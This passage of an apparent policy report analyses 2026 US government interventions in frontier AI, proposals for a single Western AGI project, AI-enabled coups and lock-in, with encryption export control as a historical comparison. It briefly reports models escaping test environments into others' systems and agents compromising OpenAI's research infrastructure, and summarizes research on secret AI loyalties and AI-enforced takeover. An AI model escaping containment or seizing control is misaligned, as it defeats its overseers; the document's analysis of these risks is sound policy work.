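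OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but on June 26, two weeks after the directive, it agreed to the government's request to give the model only to a small group of partners, and it told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the "long-term default." The administration approved a broad launch about twelve days later. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had turned down a request, and it then received an order. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the OpenAI episode as answering whether the government was singling out Anthropic, which people had been asking since June 12.

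### An unpublished framework and a signed pledge

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check which models it covers. It reportedly exempts open-weight models.

Much depends on what triggers an arrangement's requirements. Training compute is easy to measure in advance, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that developers can arrange their work to stay under a limit, and that additional training that takes little compute can make a model more capable without crossing it. Testing the model's capabilities directly avoids that problem, but if the test is classified, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it to every company in the same way.

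On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the last two words being the administration's term for AI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments, in some cases into other people's computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process.

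The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. The participants already disagree about what they signed. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

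On December 3 the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no deadline applies to the auditors' work.

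The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. One of the vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum arguing that the government couldn't trust Anthropic, and he now helps oversee a pledge that the company has signed.

### Is this licensing?

The legal basis for these steps varies a great deal, and several had none beyond somebody's agreement.

| Step in 2026 | Who decided | Legal basis | What remained in December |
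|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic, March | Secretary of War | Two procurement laws | Exclusion from the department's systems, unless the courts reverse it |
| Project Glasswing, April | Anthropic | None needed | The practice of giving selected defenders early access |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | President | General presidential authority | Classified tests and voluntary review |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Commerce Department | Export control law | A precedent |
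| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None cited | A precedent |
| Voluntary framework, August | Federal agencies | The June order | Unpublished rules |
| White House Accord, September 29 | President and six companies | None | Deadlines in December and January |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone. In its account, the president now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. Every developer saw from the June directive what might follow a refusal, so the think tank considers later cooperation voluntary "in name only."

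Critics on the other side of American politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites an earlier prediction that the order's voluntary program would work as an involuntary approval system, and presents the two June episodes as confirmation.

The administration says it has no licensing system and doesn't want one. The order supports this. Its third section, which sets up the review, specifies that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security adds that the president couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. On this view, the Commerce Department used an existing power against one danger, and OpenAI agreed to a delay it could have refused.

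The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. It does not change the export control laws, so the Commerce Department was able to remove a model from the market ten days later without violating the order.

The United States doesn't legally require developers to get a license before releasing a model, but a company about to release one with strong hacking abilities would be unwise to ignore a government request to wait. It is hard to tell how widespread this pressure is, because the public evidence comes mostly from two models in a single month, and nobody else may hear about it when a developer agrees to a delay. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. In one respect, this is worse for developers than formal licensing, which usually comes with published criteria and a way to appeal.

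The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. This would meet the same security need as the June directive and be easier to correct. But Congress couldn't have passed such a law in the few days after Fable's release, so the directive was not clearly an avoidable error. Keeping the whole August framework secret is harder to defend. Officials may have good reason to hide the hacking tests, but that doesn't explain why developers' obligations and the government's deadlines have to be secret too.

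### How a temporary measure lasts

The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are gone, but several things now make it easier to impose similar ones.

The government's reviews of AI models are secret, and *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects that most employees of AI developers lack the security clearance to find out how the models they build are reviewed. Anthropic's clearance took a year and a half. A developer that already has cleared staff, secure facilities and a working relationship with the NSA has an advantage over a newcomer, and each review adds to that advantage. These are the set-up costs and learning effects that Pierson describes. The June memorandum adds to the set-up costs, since it also calls for a reserve of outside AI experts and high-security computing centers to run future models.

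Government agencies also come to depend on what they buy. The Department of War gave itself up to 180 days to remove a single supplier, Anthropic, that it called a security risk. Immediately after acting against the company, it was still pursuing a contract with it, and told it "we are very close here." According to Lin's ruling, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in August. This is unusual treatment for a supplier suspected of sabotage, and it suggests that Claude was hard to do without. Having eight suppliers reduces agencies' dependence on each one, but the more work they build around frontier AI, the harder it will be for them to do without the industry as a whole. Developers also have more to lose by refusing a large customer's request.

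Those who get early access have an interest in keeping it, because a trusted partner can repair its software while its competitors are still waiting for the model. Just Security expects leading developers to use the arrangement to entrench themselves. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners and urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early. OpenAI wants Washington to make evaluations mandatory, and one of its executives said that no lab should make such decisions unilaterally. This is a sensible response to the unilateralist's curse, but it would also suit a company that can afford the evaluations better than its smaller rivals can.

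The danger of abuse grows when the list of partners is secret. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party an advanced model before an election and denies it to the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but such favoritism would be hard to detect if the rules were unpublished.

Finally, later officials can copy what worked. CCIA warns that the appeals court's reading of "supply chain risk" applies to any technology company that sells to the government and tries to enforce its license terms. The full court could still overturn that precedent. The June directive set a practical precedent that doesn't depend on court approval, because the industry now knows that a letter from the Commerce Department can take a frontier model offline worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and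 a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

All this makes further steps in the same direction more likely but rules out few alternatives. A later president could revoke the order, as Trump's June memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and Congress could pass a statute. Just Security concedes that the order may come to nothing, as many of Trump's initiatives have.

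### Britain and China

Britain's AISI also relies on agreements with developers that let it test models, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off. It has no power to license or block a release. It publishes many of its findings, as it did for Kimi K3, so people outside the government also learn from the arrangement. The arrangement has so far produced more knowledge than control, but a future British government could use the institute's staff and methods to run a compulsory system, much as the NSA's tests could become the basis of an American one.

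In China the state's authority is explicit. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes a government with a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products can tell them. The Commerce Ministry's July talks with developers about foreign access fit that description. Yet Chinese developers compete hard with one another, which shows that a state can tightly control what companies release without merging them.

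The institute fears a similar outcome in Washington. Once an administration can block a developer's revenue, it can begin with reasonable questions about hacking and later demand concessions on speech. An administration does have an incentive to do this, but the American interventions described here concerned military use and computer security, and courts have already ruled against the government once.

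### Closer to the state, with rivals still standing

These arrangements fall well short of centralized security. They have brought American developers closer to the government without reducing their number. When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline, competitors' models stayed on the market. The government owns none of these models, and the formal review requires developers' consent. Delaying a closed model also gains limited time, because an open-weight equivalent usually appears four to seven months later.

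The Accord somewhat resembles the close group of companies that could centralize security without a government, since the signers agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. But its four layers of control apply only to the signers' own models. They don't require Nvidia to withhold chips from a developer that ignores the standards, or Google to withhold cloud services. Of the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute, Google and Meta signed, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not.

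Having several developers isn't enough for pluralistic security, however, if none of them can refuse the state. The dispute over Claude weakened refusal as a check on the government. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the department as a customer, while the department found other suppliers who would accept its terms. The courts, the other check, have only partly restrained the government.

The arrangements therefore point toward central control over when new capabilities become available and who gets them first, while several companies continue to develop them. The December 31 and January 31 deadlines will provide some evidence of how firm that control is. If a company misses one and officials do not respond, the Accord is self-regulation, as the administration says. If they cut the company's contracts or restrict its next model, developers will have good reason to treat the pledge as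 a condition of doing business.

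## Could the leading AI project become the security system by itself?

American AI developers now work closely with their government but still compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. One project could end this competition by using AI to improve its own AI so quickly that nobody else keeps up. It might then be the only actor able to stop dangerous uses of the technology. If so, everyone else would depend on it for protection, and security would be centralized without anyone having adopted that system.

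### From research project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note from a research nonprofit, sets out the argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The argument has four steps:

1. A project builds AGI and succeeds in making it follow instructions. Somebody needs the last word on those instructions, and by default it is the project's own governing board.
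2. The AGI takes over AI research. Each improvement speeds up the next (an "intelligence explosion"), and the project soon has superintelligent AI while its rivals don't.
3. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition combined.
4. The project decides what happens to everyone else, including who may build dangerous technology.

In the note's scenario, such a project could automate over 99 percent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could also give power back, for example by publishing its models, but that would be the project's choice. *All Watched Over* is skeptical of this kind of hope and compares it to violent revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

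The note calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" and says current evidence can't rule out one that is very fast, long-lasting and concentrated in a single project. All three properties matter. Rapid progress that soon stopped would leave the leader less powerful, and a leader that relied on outside suppliers would need their continued support. The note gives no probability for a project becoming a world government.

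A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government starts with far more physical force and can take the company over. The June shutdown of Anthropic's best models partly supports this. But Anthropic had already released those models, while a research lead would come from models the company uses internally, so officials would have to notice the lead before they could act.

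A government project has no such superior, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless it shared its model weights. The note therefore suggests that a coalition of governments is more likely than a single government to keep a decisive lead. It also argues for a coalition of democracies, partly because its members could check one another.

Rivals might also act before the lead becomes decisive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) advises a government project to plan early how to use its advantage without resorting to violence, ending its adversaries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. The paper calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and says it may prove impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

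Other people could come to depend on a leading project long before it could conquer anyone. Project Glasswing gave Anthropic's chosen defenders a head start of about five months. If the head start had been five years, hospitals and banks would have had little choice but to accept Anthropic's terms.

### How much AI research does AI do?

The second step of the argument has partly begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses ratings from the company's own models to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims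 to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The table also includes OpenAI's newer numbers, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and an Anthropic experiment reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In that experiment, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions.

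| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Claude's choice of next step matched a researcher's judgment | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI's agents completed 2-to-4-hour tasks without help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI's agents completed 4-to-8-hour tasks without help | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

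The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work in August, and people still set the priorities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. One common method of extrapolating from benchmarks predicts that, at an 80 percent success rate, AI can complete tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI observes and 41 times longer than Google does. Real research is messier than a benchmark, so forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion that rely on benchmarks alone are probably too confident. Still, success rates are rising fast, doubling in seven months.

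### How much faster is progress?

Automating part of a job speeds up the whole job less than it speeds up that part. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent as long, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says a shortage of compute may matter more over time.

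Estimates of this effect vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would need to work about five times faster to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had suggested that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity boost it was then seeing, which implies a fortyfold speedup.

Later evidence fits Redwood's guess better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of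 the acceleration. If that's right, a large boost to overall progress doesn't require a fortyfold speedup in labor, unless Anthropic's researchers became about ten times more productive within months.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a reasonable commercial motive, and possibly a reasonable security one, but it means the public would know little about a lead just when it mattered most. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

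In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models in July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Is the lead getting wider?

Faster research at one company doesn't by itself widen its lead, because its rivals may be speeding up too. Let d be the leader's initial advantage, measured in months of progress at the old pace. If the leader now moves at L times the old pace and the follower at F times, then after t months the gap is

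d + (L − F) × t

Suppose the leader starts five months ahead and doubles its pace while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader is ahead by 17 months of progress at the original pace. If both double their pace, the lead stays at five months of progress at the original pace, which the follower can now make in two and a half months.

Followers can speed up by using the leader's released models in their own research and distilling them into new ones. A leader widens the gap fastest if it keeps its best research models to itself, but then it gives up the revenue from selling them.

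METR's figures suggest that Anthropic's progress may have sped up more than the field's. On a benchmark index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, compared with 1.4 times for models from all developers. But METR says the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Some or all of the difference could therefore be an artifact.

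Open-weight models may now trail the leading models by fewer months but by a larger difference in capability. AISI put them four to seven months behind in hacking in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But if the pace of progress has doubled, four to seven months of progress now equals eight to fourteen months at the old pace. This comparison is rough, because METR studied one company's models in general and AISI studied hacking.

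Nobody has shown that such a gap would be decisive. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about whether defenders could survive being six months behind. If progress keeps speeding up, a six-month lag will mean a larger difference in capability than it does now, which makes Kokotajlo's pessimism more plausible. The physical limits Davidson relies on would still apply, though.

The argument is also weak because it assumes that the leader's AI follows instructions. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of its training for two weeks. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If a leader doesn't stop to fix such problems, it may build a system that nobody controls, but stopping gives its rivals time to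 catch up.

### One Western project or several?

Some people want to combine the leading projects deliberately. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines this idea, under which the US government would either merge the existing projects or shut down all but one.

A merger would leave no Western competitors to race against. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be small, because teams inside one project can also race and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also make AI safer, for instance when companies look for faults in one another's systems.

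The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But China might respond by centralizing its own development or blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be hard to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect against theft and could use the government's best security. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and earlier. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to keep model weights away from weaker thieves more reliably than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

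The clearest effect of having only one leading project would be to concentrate power. That project would have more resources than each of several competing projects, no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the president. The government could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models but could later drop that requirement, whereas competing companies have to keep selling good products to survive.

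Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power. They are more confident that nobody should be sure either way. They acknowledge that strong security might be feasible for only one project, and that regulation might fail to restrain several. China might also lack the compute to respond, which is more plausible now that its largest data centers have turned out to be so far behind. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is under 10 percent.

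Readers who think that chance is much higher have good grounds to disagree. One of them, commenting on the paper, argued that each new AI project is another draw from Bostrom's urn, and that fewer projects are safer because a single AI that escapes control could be enough to destroy civilization. The argument is strongest if the draws are independent. But companies that use similar methods may all succeed or all fail, and a single project that rushes more could make its one draw more dangerous.

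Another commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs to steal from just one. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could provide or require good security everywhere, but the government would have to do this well at every project.

A third reply is that it's fairer to compare the two arrangements at the same level of capability than on the same date, because the danger of theft or takeover depends mostly on what the model can do. With pooled chips, a merged project might have a more capable model on any given date than separate companies would, so it might reach a given level earlier, with less time to prepare. Other commenters expect it to be slower. One pointed out that fusion research slowed drastically after it was centralized, though another thought this was simply because fusion is hard.

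### Is centralization inevitable?

If development will end up in one project anyway, it may be better to design that project carefully now. Hadshar and Davidson agree, but they reject three arguments that centralization is inevitable.

The argument from economies of scale is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. One reply is that a second project can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. For example, if AGI brought in $250 billion and cost $100 billion to train, two projects could each earn $125 billion and make a profit, but three would each lose money. However, a commenter noted that competition between similar models pushes prices down toward the cost of running them. Two projects would then share much less than $250 billion, which weakens the reply. Competition law is also an obstacle to a single project, although a government that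 wanted one could change the law.

Some argue that national security will lead the government to insist on one project, but Hadshar and Davidson think it could get what it wants through contracts and partnerships. Events in 2026 mostly support their view. The Department of War bought AI from eight companies, and officials delayed a model without owning the company that built it. If the government later decides it wants a single project, it may have stronger tools. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act might let it take so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, though experts dispute whether this would work in practice.

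The argument from a decisive strategic advantage is the most serious, because the leader could centralize power without anyone's consent. Hadshar and Davidson propose that outsiders oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. They would also require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a better algorithm counts like extra chips.

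How far behind this would leave the buyers depends on the speed of progress. If chips available for training grow 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 7.5-fold, and a tenfold difference takes

ln(10) / ln(7.5) ≈ 1.14 years

or about 14 months. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew ninefold a year, the delay would fall to about nine months. The rule limits the gap in effective compute however fast the leader moves, which a fixed delay of, say, one year wouldn't do.

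Open-weight models are already closer to the frontier than that, so the rule would have little effect today. It would start to matter if a leader pulled away, but it would then also put powerful weights in more hands, which is dangerous if attack is much easier than defense. A government would have to impose the rule while it could still make the leader obey.

### Seizing power with a smaller lead

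A small group could seize one country with a much smaller lead than it would need to dominate the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials might do this, even in an established democracy.

At present, even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* explains that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing them with a workforce loyal only to the person in charge. A developer could also build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into AI systems. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, planning and persuasion until they were strong enough to take over.

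A single AGI project would make secret loyalties and exclusive access easier, because fewer outside experts would have comparable systems. But having several projects wouldn't remove the danger, since a few people at the top of one could still keep its best models to themselves. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who staged such a coup would have to trust AI with a great deal of power, and might struggle to use other people to control it. An attempt by humans to seize power could therefore help an AI take it instead.

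Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier models with several parties. They advise governments to oversee the projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Having several suppliers gives the Department of War some protection against a disloyal developer, but the dispute over Claude suggests that it does less to protect citizens from a disloyal government.

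## How hard would an early default be to reverse?

An early default would matter less if people could undo it once they saw the results, but technical, institutional and political obstacles could stop them. Some steps can't be reversed, such as letting thousands of people copy a model's weights. Agencies, contracts and skills outlast the reasons for creating them. People who gained power from an arrangement will use that power to defend it.

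### Is only openness irreversible?

A whole security architecture faces all three obstacles to reversal, whether it starts out centralized or pluralistic. This weakens the common argument that society should begin with tight control because it can open up later but can't take back what it has released. The argument does hold for a single model. Anthropic's two best models went offline in June 2026 and returned in July, which could not have happened if their weights had been published.

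| Obstacle | From pluralistic to centralized | From centralized to pluralistic |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Nobody can recall released weights, but a government can still control new models and large data centers | An authority can publish a model in a day, but local defenses, chips and expertise take years to build |
| Institutional | Businesses and public services depend on models they run themselves | Licensing staff, secret tests and approved suppliers remain in place |
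| Political | Every state or company with strong capabilities can refuse to give them up | The authority has to agree to weaken itself |

A government that regrets allowing open models can at least stop new releases, as China's draft export controls might. Models already in circulation would remain dangerous, but newer defenses would gradually counter some of their capabilities. Centralizing security worldwide would be much harder, since every capable state would have to agree or submit.

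The main obstacle to reversing centralization is political. Nobody can recall released model weights, even if everyone regrets the release. Central control could also be permanent if the people in charge don't regret it, even if almost everyone else does. So the claim that only openness is irreversible is true only if we consider technical obstacles and ignore political ones.

### How the United States lost control of encryption

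The history of encryption provides evidence about both directions. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, American encryption policy and knowledge belonged largely to the NSA, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

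*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the US government limited encryption products for a long time, even though it couldn't stop the research. American law treated encryption as a munition, so every foreign sale needed a license that named the customer. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and two versions of a product were expensive to maintain, so many sold the weak version at home too. The export rule therefore limited what Americans could buy, although no law stopped them from using strong encryption. Diffie and Landau think the policy worked for forty of its fifty years.

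In 1992 the government agreed to ease exports of products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, while a 56-bit key would have taken about 65,000 (2^16) times as long.

By then a much stronger program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), was already spreading. Philip Zimmermann released it in 1991 to encrypt email and files. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill proposed that communications companies should ensure the government could read their customers' messages. PGP soon reached other countries, and customs officials investigated Zimmermann for illegal export. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. MIT Press had meanwhile published the code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge it.

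The White House tried to regain control in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, which would hand over their halves when investigators had legal authority for a wiretap. Adoption was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of the chips to make them the standard. Two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favorable. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while disabling the government's access.

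Officials then proposed that private companies hold the keys. In 1996 they offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if the companies promised to build in a way to recover keys. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop key recovery, but in 1997 the OECD declined to endorse the idea and the European Commission rejected it. A 1999 study counted over 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. That year a bill to loosen the export rules had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority. In September the administration gave in, and in January 2000 it removed most export limits on retail products, whatever their key length. Some controls remained, including on sales to foreign governments.

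### Why the government couldn't get control back

For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute. They found little support for the idea that PGP defeated the policy because nobody could withdraw the software once it was released. Most people found PGP too hard to use, and Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, remembered it as "background noise".

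McConnell and most of the others thought the main cause was industry's fear of losing foreign customers, who would not buy products that let the American government read their communications. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, said that nobody had examined this argument very closely. One NSA official disagreed and gave most credit to court rulings that treated computer code as protected speech. Eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier are limited evidence, but the dates also count against a purely technical explanation. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the chip, yet the government pursued the wider policy for another three years.

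The technical obstacle to controlling encryption mattered mostly because it strengthened the political one. Foreign companies could supply strong encryption, so American companies had a lot to lose from controls and a good argument against them. How hard an AI default would be to reverse may likewise depend on who would lose money if a government tried to restore control, and on whether customers could go elsewhere, as Chinese open-weight models already allow them to do.

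The case also shows that central control can end after decades, though it ended less completely than it seemed to. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a long, secret NSA effort to weaken commercial encryption. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. The old rules also left technical damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s. Kehl and colleagues report that the flaw affected hundreds of thousands of websites, and possibly millions.

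### Where AI differs from encryption

The biggest difference between encryption and AI is hardware. Diffie and Landau observe that strong encryption seemed to cost no more to run than weak encryption, so a government couldn't limit it by limiting computers. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that Clipper needed expensive hardware just when ordinary software was becoming able to handle encryption. Leading AI models, by contrast, depend on large numbers of specialized chips, so a government that wanted to restore central control could start with data centers.

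This advantage shrinks as the computing power needed for a given capability falls. A government that waits until a capability needs only a laptop will be in much the same position as the Clinton administration was.

Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, while an AI model can help them attack others. A disaster involving AI could create far more demand for control than encryption ever faced. After the September 11 attacks, one senator called for new limits on encryption and dropped the idea within weeks, though there was no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers. The AI industry is also more divided than the computer industry was in the 1990s, so a government that wanted to restrict open-weight models would have the support of some powerful companies.

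In both cases, though, the government depends on other people's cooperation. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled that everyone knew the encryption policy would fail if companies didn't want it to work. Advanced AI could make such cooperation unnecessary.

### How AI could make an institution last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. Such an institution would have to preserve its goal, carry it out and prevent anyone from disrupting it.

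Preserving the goal is the easiest part. An institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that understands the goal in detail and consult it on hard cases, whereas later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new problem. The institution could also keep many copies of the mind and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are corrupt is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. Keeping the copies in different places prevents a local disaster from damaging them all at once.

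To carry out the goal, the institution would use AI systems in place of officials and soldiers. These systems would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to a tested state and having less-informed copies supervise the ones that have learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and see whether they agree. If some line of thought kept corrupting its systems, the institution could forbid them to pursue it. In an extreme case, it could stop philosophy or technological progress altogether.

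Finally, the institution would have to stop other people from overthrowing it. Past governments fell to foreign invasion, bad successions, new technologies or rebellions, and many rebellions succeeded because soldiers joined them or stood aside. AI systems loyal to the institution would do neither, and could watch everyone else. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost would fall to between $300 and $15,000 within ten years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary. An institution might only need to stop people from building very destructive weapons, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

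The argument assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and that someone works out how to give it the intended goals. If nobody does, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which would not make the future any easier to change. They are confident in the parts of the argument about preserving goals and preventing disruption, but less sure that they have identified every way an AI's values could drift.

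The third assumption is that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic power, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. This excludes the rivals who usually bring governments down. The argument therefore shows how durable a central authority could become after gaining such power, but it is little help in judging whether one will gain it. Finnveden and colleagues make claims about what is feasible and mostly leave aside how likely it is.

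### MacAskill's case for lasting effects

The philosopher Will MacAskill does address likelihood in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects several technologies to give people more control over the distant future. Besides enforcing a constitution with AGI, leaders might live indefinitely, design the values of the next generation, or alter their own minds so their views never change. Other developments would remove sources of disruption. A civilization that had invented nearly everything would face no more upheavals from new technology, and a single dominant power would have no competitors.

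A government wouldn't need all this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can probably hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power keeps falling. A regime with a constant 10 percent risk per decade has a 35 percent chance of surviving a century, but only about 1 chance in 38,000 of surviving a thousand years. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every decade, the regime's chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81 percent.

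Pluralistic security could become permanent too. MacAskill points out that if defense becomes far easier than attack and stays that way, no power can conquer another, and the initial distribution of resources could last forever. This complicates Buterin's vision of strong defenses everywhere, because defenses that protect people from tyrants abroad would also protect any tyrant who already held territory when the defenses matured. Countries could also make their arrangements permanent by treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it.

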